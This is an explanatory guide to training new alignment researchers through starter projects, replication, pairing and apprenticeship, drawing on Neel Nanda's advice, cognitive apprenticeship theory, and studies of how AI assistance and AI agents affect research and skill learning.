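# Starter projects, pairing and apprenticeship for new alignment researchers

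## What the methods are and what they are meant to teach

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to find out when they don't. Newcomers range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals and the occasional professor, and most research teams train them by giving them research to do. Some newcomers are hires, and others are fellows, who do research with a mentor in a paid, fixed-term placement. Employers often use these fellowships to find hires. No alignment employer seems to have published its onboarding procedure for hires, so most public information about training comes from fellowships, and claims about how to train hires usually rest on experience with fellows.

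Four methods come up again and again. In each of them the mentor is the experienced researcher who guides the newcomer's work.

- A starter project is a first piece of real work that someone else has scoped and that a newcomer can finish in days or a few weeks.
- Replication means reproducing a published result from its description, with or without the original code.
- Pairing means that two people, here the newcomer and the mentor, work on the same task at the same time.
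- Apprenticeship means months of real research under a mentor who gradually hands over the decisions.

Hana is a hypothetical software engineer who has just joined an interpretability team. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour, often by examining its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Hana encounters all four methods in her first year. The tasks and hours below are invented, but the proportions are meant to be realistic.

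| Method | Hana's task | Who chooses the problem | Who knows the answer | Mentor's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starter project | Check whether the team's lie detector still works on a newer model | The mentor | Nobody yet, though the mentor has a fair guess | 3 hours over one week |
| Replication | Reproduce a published finding about why a chat model refuses some requests | The mentor | Anyone who has read the paper | 2 hours over two weeks |
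| Pairing | Find out why a training run is giving odd results | The mentor, whose own work it is | Nobody | 4 hours for a four-hour session |
| Apprenticeship | Study how chat models keep track of what a user asked for | The mentor at first, Hana later | Nobody | 1 hour a week, so 26 hours over six months |

Replication takes the least of the mentor's time because Hana can check her graph against the published one without help. However, somebody else has already made the interesting decisions, such as which question to ask and what to claim at the end. In pairing, she watches the mentor make such decisions, but every hour she spends also takes an hour of the mentor's time. Apprenticeship takes little of the mentor's time in any one week but a lot in total, and it is the only one of the four methods in which Hana chooses a problem herself.

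### Research judgment

All four methods teach ordinary technical skills, such as writing experiment code. Mentors hope they also teach research judgment, the ability to decide well where no rule settles the matter, which researchers often call "taste". In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda describes taste as an intuitive understanding of what good research looks like, which draws on deep knowledge of the domain, familiarity with good and bad work, and a picture of which problems matter. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had supervised more than 20 papers when he wrote it, thinks that talent plays a part but that people mostly learn taste.

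Nanda uses "taste" to cover the judgment a researcher needs throughout a project, while most people usually mean only the choice of a research problem. He divides the work after that choice into three phases, each with its own typical decision.

The first phase is exploring. The researcher starts from a vague question, such as "what changes in a language model during chat fine-tuning?" (the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), and tries to gather information quickly. Suppose Hana notices that one layer of the network behaves strangely on prompts that contain a date. She can spend two days on the anomaly or note it down and move on. There is no rule for choosing, and most anomalies are boring. Nanda adds that junior researchers often get stuck here because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and a clear next step, so they feel they are failing at the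 second phase while they are still in the first.

In the second phase the researcher tests a hypothesis. One of Nanda's examples is whether chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the special marker that closes the user's turn. Hana could train a small classifier to read the prompt's topic from the activations at that marker. If the classifier succeeds, she learns only that the information is present there, and it may be present everywhere else too. Alternatively, she could replace the activations at the marker with those from a different prompt, see whether the model's reply changes topic, and repeat the swap at a neighbouring position for comparison. The second experiment distinguishes the hypothesis from its rivals much better, and recognising that before working on the first for a week takes judgment.

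Hana then writes up her results. She has a striking claim that holds on one model and a duller claim that holds on four. Nanda warns that readers will take away only a few claims, so Hana has to pick the story that is both interesting and defensible and leave out the rest.

### Feedback loops

In his other 2025 advice to newcomers, Nanda sorts research skills by the length of their feedback loops, meaning the time between making a decision and learning whether it was right. He does this because people learn faster when the loop is shorter.

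- Minutes to hours: writing, running and debugging experiments, and reading the result of a single one.
- Days: understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck, and writing up results.
- Weeks: deciding which experiment comes next, when to abandon a direction, and which ideas are bad without having to try them.
- Months: coming up with good research ideas.

Nanda acknowledges that the sorting is rough by marking exceptions within each group. Hana learns within a minute whether her code runs, but she may take weeks to discover that it used the wrong text format and silently corrupted every number, or she may never find out.

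He concludes that newcomers should first learn the skills that give fast feedback, and rely on others for the slower ones in the meantime. Somebody who can't yet choose a good problem should take one from a mentor, or extend an existing paper, and use the project to practise running and interpreting experiments. This is a reason to start with small projects and replications, which exercise the fast skills and leave the choice of problem to someone else. Both are unlikely to be enough, though, because a newcomer could complete a dozen of them without practising the decisions whose results take months to arrive.

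Slow feedback also leaves people overconfident. Nanda observes that newcomers commonly form strong convictions about research directions well before they form correct ones. He often mentors people who arrive too attached to a flawed idea, and he finds that seeing a few exciting ideas fail helps them a lot.

### The mentor's verdicts as labelled examples

A mentor helps with the slow skills in particular because she can give feedback sooner and more often than finished projects do. Suppose Hana finishes four projects a year. She gets only four chances a year to learn whether a problem was worth choosing, and each result is hard to interpret because a project can also fail through a bug or bad luck. If she also brings ten decisions to a weekly meeting with her mentor, she gets 450 judgments from her mentor over 45 working weeks, each within minutes of asking.

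Nanda compares this to machine learning. In supervised learning, a system trains on examples labelled with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, it acts, later receives a reward or penalty, and has to determine which of its actions led to it. Doing research alone resembles slow reinforcement learning, while a mentor provides what Nanda calls "supervised data". The mentor has seen many projects succeed and fail, and can pass on some of that experience by giving a verdict, so the newcomer doesn't have to live through it.

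Hearing verdicts is not enough to learn from them, so Nanda recommends a routine, which for Hana would go like this:

1. Before the meeting she writes down the decisions she faces, what she expects her mentor to say about each, and why.
2. The mentor gives a verdict and the reasoning behind it.
3. Where the verdict differs from her prediction, she asks what the mentor noticed that she missed. She then repeats the argument in her own words and asks for corrections.
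4. When the experiment or project ends, she goes back over the decision and asks whether it turned out well, and whether luck, execution or judgment explains the outcome.

The prediction in step 1 matters because almost any sensible advice sounds obvious once you've heard it. If Hana has written down her guess, she can't persuade herself that she knew it all along.

The mechanism depends on two assumptions, and either can fail.

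One assumption is that the mentor's verdicts are good. A mentee learns a wrong verdict just as quickly as a right one. Nanda says that many mentors are not great researchers, or have taste that suits some other field. Even good researchers revise their verdicts. By September 2025 Nanda no longer recommended studying toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, a line of work to which he had contributed. He also described incremental research on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's activations into more readable parts, as the tail end of a fad, and he included some of his own papers in the criticism. Someone who had copied his taste a few years earlier would probably have copied his enthusiasm for both. Step 4 offers some protection because it compares the mentor's verdict with what actually happened, but that feedback still comes slowly.

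The other assumption is that the newcomer learns the reasons for the mentor's choices. Hana's mentor preferred the swapping experiment to the classifier because the classifier could have succeeded whether or not the hypothesis was true. If Hana remembers that reason and not just the preference, she can check her next experiment for the same flaw, even on a topic the mentor has never thought about.

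Nanda bases all this on his own experience and cautions that it may not generalise to other people. He has mentored a lot, and his account of how mentoring could work is plausible, but he did not measure whether his mentees' judgment improved faster than it would have without him.

### Cognitive apprenticeship

Education researchers had worked through much of the same problem decades earlier. In *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, Collins, Brown and Newman (1986) asked how schools could teach thinking the way craftsmen teach a trade. The report became a widely known book chapter in 1989. Their model was a West African tailoring shop that the anthropologist Jean Lave had studied. Apprentices there watch a master, then try the task with help, which the master withdraws as they improve. They sew precut pieces into garments before they learn to cut the pieces, so they know what a whole garment involves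 before they have to get every part right. They begin with drawers, which have straight lines and few pieces, and go on to blouses.

Collins and colleagues point out that this works in tailoring because the apprentice can see the master's process, and the link between process and product is clear enough that mistakes are easy to see. In reading, writing and mathematics, the work happens in somebody's head, and the same is true of research. Hana can't see why her mentor glanced at a graph and dismissed it, and her mentor can't see the bad assumption behind her next experiment. Both have to deliberately make their thinking visible, and Collins and colleagues describe six methods for doing so, illustrated here with examples from Hana's work.

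- Modelling: the expert performs the task while voicing the thoughts behind it. Hana's mentor reads a new graph aloud, including the guesses that he makes and drops.
- Coaching: the expert watches the learner work and offers hints, feedback and reminders tied to what she is doing at that moment.
- Scaffolding: the expert carries the parts of the task that the learner can't yet manage, then gradually stops, which the authors call fading. The mentor supplies the research question and some working code, and next time only the question.
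- Articulation: the learner has to state her knowledge and reasoning. Hana explains why she expects an experiment to settle the matter.
- Reflection: the learner compares her way of solving the problem with the expert's, for example by going back over a finished project together.
- Exploration: the expert pushes the learner to set problems as well as solve them. (Nanda uses the same word for something else, the early information-gathering phase of a project.)

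The first three methods are the core of the theory. Articulation and reflection give the learner conscious control over what she has picked up, and fading eventually leads to exploration. Nanda's routine of predicting the mentor's answer and then paraphrasing the reasons amounts to articulation and reflection.

The older theory adds two points that the picture of labelled examples leaves out. First, Collins and colleagues want a teacher to choose tasks that grow in complexity and variety. In a workplace, apprentices practise whatever the day's business requires, which they call "one of the great inefficiencies of traditional apprenticeship". By that standard, a well-chosen starter project or replication has an advantage over pairing on whatever the mentor is doing that day. Second, they suspect that experts can't put all of their strategies into words, because those strategies arise from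 solving problems in context. If so, even a generous mentor's stated reasons are incomplete, and a newcomer also needs to watch the mentor work and practise alongside them.

*Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a later version of the theory published for schoolteachers by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union, reports results for reciprocal teaching, in which pupils and teacher take turns leading a discussion of a text. In a pilot study with individual poor readers, comprehension scores rose from 15 to 85 percent after about twenty sessions. Six months later they were at 60 percent, and they returned to 85 after one more session. In classroom groups of four to seven, scores rose from about 40 to 80 percent. These gains are large, but they concern schoolchildren and a skill that can be tested the same day. The article also says it focuses on reading, writing and mathematics partly because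 they rest on relatively few concepts and facts, which makes them especially suitable for the method. Alignment research requires much more background knowledge, so the results support the theory only modestly there.

### The case for reading first

That need for background knowledge is the best argument for starting with books, papers and courses. Nanda says research taste depends partly on a conceptual framework, meaning enough knowledge of the field's mechanisms, main results and standard techniques to reason about why an experiment would work or fail. He thinks this is much easier to learn from papers and existing teaching materials than intuition is. Researchers also need it early. When Hana's mentor says that a classifier's success proves little, she can't use the remark unless she already knows what activations are and what such a classifier does.

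Reading also takes no time from mentors, who are in short supply, and any number of newcomers can read the same paper. Newcomers can ask a language model to explain a difficult passage or quiz them on it, and Nanda urges them to do so often.

Papers can even supply examples for training judgment. Nanda suggests reading the introduction, stopping to predict the methods and main results, and then reading on to compare. Hana could do this with several papers in the time one experiment of her own would take. The examples are skewed, since researchers mostly publish ideas that worked. Nanda also warns that newcomers too readily assume that everything in a paper was done for a good reason, and reading gives Hana no chance to ask why the authors didn't try the obvious alternative.

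Advocates of apprenticeship agree with much of this. Collins and colleagues write that active readers, who test their understanding as they go, learn things "that apprenticeship can never teach". But they add that few people become active readers on their own, and that passive readers learn less than apprentices, who have to use what they know. Nanda also accepts the need for reading, but he recommends spending at most a month on the basics, mixed with coding exercises, before starting research. He has seen too many people from academic backgrounds spend months on papers before writing any code. So the two sides differ mainly over how long a newcomer should read before starting research. Nanda's month is a rule of thumb for one unusually hands-on field, and the sensible period could well be longer in more theoretical parts of alignment, where there are fewer quick experiments to learn from.

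## Choosing and scoping a starter project

Once Hana knows the basics, her mentor can give her a first piece of real work. Setting it up takes perhaps half an hour, and how he does it heavily affects how much she learns. The steps go in this order because each narrows the choices in the next.

1. Name the skill. The mentor decides what Hana should practise, because that determines how much he supplies. If she needs practice at designing controls, he can give her working code. If she needs practice at writing experiment code, he shouldn't.
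2. Choose a question with a quick answer. Hana should have a first graph within a day or two, and she should learn something whether the answer is yes or no. "How do language models represent emotion?" is far too broad. "Does adding this vector to GPT-2's activations make its text happier?" would do.
3. Fix the time limit, in working days, before anyone knows how the work will go. The project ends on that day even if it's a mess.
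4. Write down predictions. Hana and her mentor each note the result they expect and how confident they are, without seeing the other's note.
5. Set a checkpoint a little before halfway. Hana should owe her mentor something specific by then, such as one graph, and both should already know what they'll do if she doesn't have it.
6. Hold a review at the end. They compare the results with the predictions and go back over the main decisions, including any that worked out by luck.

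The time limit and the checkpoint are there because a research question has no clear stopping point. There is always another model to try or another objection to answer, and a newcomer is badly placed to judge which of them matter. These limits may seem fussy to someone used to ordinary software work, where people can stop once a feature works.

### Nanda's mini-projects

In 2025, Nanda advised newcomers to start with two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. In these projects, they practise exploring and testing hypotheses, and leave idea generation and polished writing for later. They needn't worry about whether a question is new or fashionable, because the purpose is to learn the craft.

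Nanda recommends that a newcomer explore quickly, producing a new graph every few minutes if the experiments are fast enough. If she has learned nothing in two hours, she should switch to another approach, and after two or three dead ends she can drop the problem. When a hunch starts to look right, she should try to disprove it. Nanda also suggests keeping a running list of what she believes, with the experiments that support each belief.

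Every project ends with at least an hour of review, in which the newcomer asks what she tried, what worked, which mistakes she made, and what she would change next time. That hour is about an eighth of a one-day project, but it is worth the time because the project's output will be thrown away and she will keep only what she learns.

After three or four weeks, the projects gradually grow into sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint, the researcher spends an hour or two reviewing it, then decides whether to continue or move on. Nanda's default is to move on, so the researcher continues a project only if it looks truly promising.

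Rough arithmetic shows why the default might be sensible. Suppose Hana has twelve weeks and one in five of her ideas is any good. If she spends all twelve weeks on her first idea, there is a 20% chance that it is good. If she gives each idea two weeks and drops the failures, she can test four ideas in eight weeks. The chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and she still has at least four weeks to develop it. This assumes that two weeks is long enough to tell a good idea from a bad one, which is optimistic for someone new. A mentor can help by judging whether a failure was due to the idea or to the way she tested it.

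Nanda wrote this advice mainly for people without a mentor, so he says little about who sets the question or who attends the review. He also wrote it for interpretability, where many experiments on small models finish in minutes. Someone who studies how people's trust in a chatbot changes over a month can't complete a cycle in five days. She could pilot the questionnaire on three colleagues, which is probably the nearest equivalent.

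### Which task to give

Software companies regularly choose first tasks for new staff. For *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021), Ju, Sajnani and colleagues interviewed 32 developers who had recently joined a team at Microsoft and 15 managers who had recently taken on a new developer. They found three strategies, which managers often followed without thinking of them as strategies.

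| Strategy | First tasks | Managers who used it | Developers who experienced it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple-Complex | Small, well-defined tasks that gradually get harder | 12 of 15 | 14 of 32 |
| Priority-First | Whatever is most urgent for the team | 2 of 15 | 12 of 32 |
| Exploration-Based | Loosely defined tasks with uncertain outcomes | 1 of 15 | 6 of 32 |

One manager's version of Simple-Complex began with a week of trivial bugs and settings, followed by two or three weeks of small bugs and features. The developer then spent three to nine months becoming an expert in one area, and eventually designed new features herself. Of the twelve developers who started on urgent work, eight called their tasks challenging, and one said she had no confidence at all and wondered why her manager had started her that way. Another enjoyed starting on urgent work because the whole team was too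 busy to mind his questions or mistakes. Both managers who started new developers on urgent work had them work alongside an experienced developer at first.

Four-fifths of the managers said they started people on easy tasks, but fewer than half of the developers had started that way. The managers didn't necessarily manage the developers in the sample, so the difference could be due to who agreed to talk. Managers may also intend to start people on easy tasks but give them harder ones when there's a deadline.

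Ju and colleagues followed up with surveys, but only 189 of 1,629 developers and 37 of 754 managers replied. Of the managers, 86% said they would use Simple-Complex for a junior developer and 49% for a senior one. Under 6% preferred Exploration-Based for juniors, compared with 28% for seniors. The study is good evidence of what managers do and how it feels, but weak evidence of what works, because it didn't measure how much anyone learned.

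With that caution, it still helps with three choices that a research mentor has to make.

Easy tasks seem the better default, with urgent ones reserved for weeks when somebody can sit beside the newcomer. But the task has to be easy as research. Hana may have shipped software for ten years, but she has never had to decide whether a graph supports a claim, so as a researcher she is a junior. In the developer survey, 88% agreed that frequently delivering tasks builds confidence. In research, this only works if a clear negative result counts as delivering. If the mentor counts only a positive result as success, the newcomer may be unable to finish the task however well she works.

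The mentor should usually assign the problem, since choosing a good one is among the slowest skills to learn. An open-ended problem can also be stressful. One junior developer at Microsoft got an open-ended investigation, away from the main product, to allow learning without time pressure, but felt pressure anyway because colleagues were delivering things and the investigation wasn't finished. The best arguments for letting the newcomer choose are that people work harder on questions they care about and that she will have to learn to choose eventually. As a compromise, the mentor can offer her three suitable questions and let her pick the follow-up experiment herself.

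It is less clear whether the team should need the result, and the Microsoft managers disagreed about this too. Some looked for high-priority tasks because these made the new person visible, and others deliberately avoided them. Useful work gives colleagues a reason to read the result and shows the newcomer how the team operates. But if someone is waiting for the answer, Hana can't treat stopping as the default, and her mentor will be tempted to take over when she falls behind. Nanda's throwaway projects avoid both problems. A sensible order is one or two exercises that nobody needs, then something the team would like to know but can wait another month for, such as whether its lie detector works on a newer model. Replicating a known result is another common first project, and it has the advantage that the answer already exists.

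Whatever the task, the mentor should explain why the answer matters. Fourteen of the 32 developers said it helped when their manager described the big picture before assigning a task, and some who hadn't heard it struggled. The tailors Collins and colleagues describe learn what a whole garment looks like for much the same reason.

### A five-day brief

One of Nanda's coding exercises, building a steering vector for happiness, becomes a good starter project with a few additions. It runs on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that fits on a laptop.

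A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to push its output in some direction. GPT-2 Small represents each word or word fragment as a list of 768 numbers and updates that list in twelve successive layers. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Each layer adds to the list instead of overwriting it, so a researcher can add a steering vector in the same way.

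To find out what to add, Hana has another language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. She runs them all through GPT-2 and records the residual stream at the middle layer, at the last word of each prompt. Then she averages each group and subtracts:

*v* = (*h*₁ + … + *h*₃₂)/32 − (*s*₁ + … + *s*₃₂)/32

Here each *h* is the list of 768 numbers from one happy prompt, and each *s* is the list from one sad prompt. If the happy prompts average 2.0 in some position and the sad ones average 0.5, then *v* is 1.5 in that position. If both average 3.0, perhaps because that number reflects the prompts being in English, then *v* is 0 there. Subtracting removes what the two groups share and leaves the difference between them, which she hopes is mostly happiness.

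Finally, she has GPT-2 continue some neutral sentences, and at every step she adds α*v* to the residual stream, where α sets the strength. Another language model rates how happy each continuation sounds. In Nanda's exercise, the rating should go up.

A newcomer who gets that far has shown that she can run the technique, but not that *v* has much to do with happiness. A large push in any direction might change the text in ways that the rater scores highly. So Hana's brief, whose details are invented, adds a control.

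- Skill: designing a control and interpreting the result.
- Question: does *v* make the text happier because of its direction, or would any push of the same size do it?
- Experiment: 20 neutral openings, such as "On Tuesday I went to", with four strengths and three vectors. That makes 240 continuations, plus 20 with no push at all.
- Controls: a random vector, and a "shuffled" vector that Hana computes in the same way as *v* after dividing the 64 prompts into two mixed groups, each with 16 happy and 16 sad prompts. She rescales both to the length of *v*.
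- Hana's predictions: an 80% chance that *v* raises the average rating by at least one point out of ten while the text stays readable, and a 90% chance that neither control moves it by more than half a point.
- Her mentor's predictions: only 60% for the first, because GPT-2 Small barely stays readable to begin with, and 90% for the second.
- Checkpoint: at the end of day two, one graph of happiness rating against strength for *v*.
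- Stopping rule: if that line is still flat at noon on day three, the experiments stop and Hana writes up what she has ruled out.
- Finish: the controls on day three, one follow-up of Hana's choice on day four, and a one-page write-up and the review on day five. There are no extensions.

Hana can learn most from the details of the controls. The rescaling matters because the two mixed groups have nearly the same average, so the difference between them is tiny. Without rescaling, she would be comparing a strong push with a weak one and would wrongly conclude that direction explained the different results. The shuffled vector is also a tougher test than the random one because it points in a direction in which real text varies, while a random direction may have little effect on the network.

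If the line is flat at the checkpoint, her mentor can suggest setting α to an absurdly large value, such as 1,000, which should turn the text to gibberish. If the text stays coherent, the code isn't adding the vector. If it turns to gibberish, she may have the sign backwards or may have tried strengths that were too small.

A positive result needs care as well. The rating might climb only at the highest strength, where the text reads "happy happy wonderful happy". The rater may give that a nine, but it would be odd to say the model is writing more cheerfully. Or, if the happy prompts are mostly about weddings and the sad ones about funerals, *v* may carry the topic, and Hana should rebuild it from matched pairs, such as "My brother called and I felt wonderful" and the same sentence with "terrible". She won't see either problem in the graph, so she has to read a few dozen continuations herself,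 preferably before she sees the ratings.

The mentor spends half an hour on the brief, half an hour at the checkpoint and an hour on the review. With another hour for questions during the week, that comes to three hours.

### How much to leave to AI agents

An AI agent could probably complete Hana's whole brief in an afternoon. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. Most starter projects are almost exactly this kind of work.

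OpenAI measured this itself, partly by having an AI system judge which tasks had succeeded. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Even so, a completed starter project, which used to be decent evidence that a newcomer could do the work, may now show only that she has access to an agent. The mentor therefore has to decide which parts the newcomer should do herself.

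Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial on a small version of this question. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks using Trio. Half of them had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind the library.

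According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. (Anthropic employed one of the two authors and funded the other through its fellowship.) The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but either way the gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The groups differed most on the debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

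Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had used AI by how they used it.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
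| Repeatedly had it find or fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |

This table is weak evidence about which habits are good or bad, because the groups are tiny and the participants chose their own way of working. The people who asked thoughtful questions may have been better programmers to begin with. Other evidence is less encouraging about the seemingly good habits. *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) reports that students who used AI for explanations and debugging did no better in assessments taken without AI. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help made no detectable difference to how well people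 understood code, though their slower reactions suggested a higher mental load.

The trial also differs from a starter project. It lasted about an hour, with a quiz immediately afterwards, and participants were told to work as fast as possible. More than half of them had been coding for at least seven years. The trial used GPT-4o in a chat window, which is far weaker than the agents Hana can use. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because typing a question at least makes people think about what they don't understand, but they didn't test this.

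Nanda's experience seems to suggest the opposite. He supervises fellows at MATS, a programme that places newcomers with alignment researchers for a few months. In September 2025 he wrote that his fellows from six months earlier had been strikingly better than those from a year earlier, and he attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models. He thinks it is a mistake not to use them as a core part of writing research code.

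These claims can both be true, because Nanda was describing what his fellows could do with AI, while the quiz measured what people knew without it. His fellows might have produced better papers while learning less about their own code, but nobody has checked whether they did. The cohorts may also have differed for other reasons, such as stronger applicants or a more experienced mentor.

His fellows are also a highly selected group, which may matter. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use in their practice records went with slower improvement, but this wasn't true of those who had made the rosters of two elite contests. The study can't establish the direction of causation, though it fits the idea that skilled people use AI to practise more and weaker ones use it to avoid practising.

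Knowing where agents still fail helps in deciding what Hana should do by hand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one paper per agent, with six days and $3,000 of model use each. The agents did all of the engineering, including fixing broken servers and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers as if for a major conference and clearly rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

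The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors' early ones, but went wrong afterwards. One had set aside about 42 hours to explore three methods, got a mildly positive result from the first, and ignored the other two after five hours. The other ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours, using weak tests on artificially altered data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work. Both had AI reviewers that raised many of the complaints the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again. Both finished with more than half the money unspent.

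When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures, although that agent found better data. Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. The team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research. They add that agents might do better on incremental questions, and most starter projects are incremental. An agent might therefore well judge all of Hana's five-day brief correctly. The reason for her to do parts of it by hand is that she is training for the kind of project that agents got wrong.

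On that reasoning, Hana should do the following herself.

- Write the question, the predictions and the stopping rule, before she consults an AI about any of them.
- Choose the data and the controls. Both sets of human reviewers objected to the agents' data.
- Write the core of the technique once, and fix her own errors. In the steering project this is a few dozen lines that record the activations, subtract the averages and add the vector back.
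- Read the raw outputs.
- Decide whether to continue, and write the conclusion in her own words.

An agent can install the software, run all 260 continuations, call the rating model and draw the graphs. At the end it can criticize the write-up, as long as Hana decides which of its objections is the serious one. Once she has built a steering vector by hand, she has little reason to build the next one that way.

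No experiment has tested this division of labour, and it can slow the work down. Working by hand took people hardly any longer than using the 2024 chat assistant. Compared with using a current agent, it could turn an afternoon's work into most of a week's, and that delay will matter to a busy team. But a newcomer who can't debug the technique can't tell when an agent has got it wrong, so somebody senior has to review all of the agent's work for her.

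Rules about AI use are also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway, and after stricter warnings about a quarter still did. They were paid crowd workers, who had less reason than Hana to care about learning. But *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also found that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once they no longer had it. Hana can ask an agent in the next window with almost no effort. Her mentor would do better to have her explain the core code line by line at the checkpoint, then change one line and ask her what will happen.

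### How starter projects go wrong

The most common failure is probably choosing a question that is too big. An early sign is that the newcomer can't sketch the first graph she expects to make, including its axes. A later sign is that her updates are all about infrastructure. For example, she might describe a general framework for steering any model but have no results from the one model she meant to steer. The mentor can cut the project to one model, one dataset and one claim, and should do so no later than the checkpoint.

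Projects that need a lot of computing power fail for a related reason. If an experiment takes a minute, Hana has time for hundreds of mistakes in five days. If it runs overnight, she gets four results, and if it takes two days, she gets two, the first of which will probably contain a bug. An experiment is too slow if she spends her days waiting or skips a control because it would take another run. It usually helps to use a smaller model, test on a few hundred examples instead of the full set, or try a prompt before training anything. Employers look for experience running large training jobs, but that is better learned in a separate project, with somebody nearby who has done it before.

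Sometimes nobody needs the result of a starter project. This is fine if everyone knows the project is an exercise, but demoralising if the newcomer thought she was contributing and then finds that no one has opened her write-up. A mentor can check beforehand by asking who would do something differently if the answer to the project's question were yes. If he can't name anyone, he should tell her the work is practice. He may also keep postponing the review without noticing, which is another sign that nobody needs the result.

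The newcomer may also become too attached to a bad idea. Some signs are that she is almost 100% confident in her predictions, treats failed experiments as bugs and successful ones as findings, and has planned the paper before she has a graph. If, as Nanda finds, people learn a lot from seeing such ideas fail, a five-day project lets her learn this way without losing much time. Before she runs anything, her mentor can ask her to write down which result would make her give up the idea. If she can't think of one, that is worth discussing before she starts.

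A strict stopping rule can cause the opposite mistake. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on tests too weak to show much. A newcomer who has learned to drop things quickly could easily do the same and conclude that the idea is false. When Hana reports that something didn't work, her mentor should ask whether her experiment would have detected the effect if it existed. If she tried one layer and five prompts, it probably wouldn't have. She can still stop on schedule, but she should record the idea in her notes as untested.

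## Replicating a known result

A flat graph in a starter project could mean that there is no effect or that Hana's code is broken. If she is replicating a paper that shows a steep line, a flat one is a good reason to look for a bug. Papers also report intermediate numbers, such as the size of the dataset after filtering or the model's accuracy before training. Hana can check her work against these and find mistakes within hours that she might otherwise never notice.

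A new researcher replicating a paper knows she has finished when her numbers match the published ones. This is helpful, but it gives her no practice at deciding whether another week of debugging is worthwhile when there may be nothing to find, which she'll have to do in her own research. She also gets no practice at choosing a problem.

Researchers who know the answer in advance can also pick up the bad habit of hunting for bugs only until their numbers agree with it. Matthew Rahtz (2018) gives an example in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. During a final tidy-up of his code, he noticed a mistake in how he had implemented dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When he fixed it, training stopped working altogether. Without the tidy-up, he would have replicated the result but misunderstood why his code worked.

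### The procedure

1. Choose a paper that is cheap to run and has one clear claim. Hana will need dozens of runs, so each should take an hour or two at most. She should be able to state the claim in a sentence with a number in it. Rahtz also advises avoiding papers whose methods need several parts to work together. For a first replication, the mentor should pick a result that somebody else has already reproduced, since a known answer is only useful if it's right.
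2. Predict the methods and results. Hana uses Nanda's exercise of stopping after the introduction. She writes down her own experiment, controls and expected result, then reads on and tries to explain every difference from the authors' version. This takes about an hour and recovers some of the practice in judgment that replication otherwise leaves out.
3. Fix the smallest target. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested how well AI agents reproduce machine learning papers. For each paper they chose the cheapest setup that still supported the main claim, and they recorded the published value and how close an agent had to get before any agent started. Hana can do the same. If a paper reports results for five models and nine datasets, she might start with the smallest model and one dataset.
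4. Check each part before the expensive run. The most common mistake among the agents, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. When successful agents had to rebuild a component, they first checked it against a figure in the paper.
5. Log every discrepancy with a guess at its cause and a test of the guess. Small ones count too. Rahtz ignored a slight, mysterious slowdown in his program and so missed a bug for several months.
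6. Add one small extension, changing one thing only. The best candidate is often the experiment Hana proposed in step 2, because she can now find out whether the authors had a good reason not to run it.

### When to allow the original code

Rebuilding a method from its description teaches the most, but it is slow and often fails. In the trial by Salunkhe and colleagues, the best agent reproduced 41% of papers with released code, data and trained models, while the best agent reproduced 15% of papers without released code. The missing code probably explains much of the gap, but it may not explain all of it because the two groups contained different papers.

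A reasonable default is for Hana to write the core of the method herself and take everything else from the paper, including the data, the exact test questions and the standard training software. Rahtz similarly advises using an existing version of a reinforcement learning algorithm if it is only one component of a larger system, because otherwise you can never be sure whether the algorithm or the rest of the system caused a failure.

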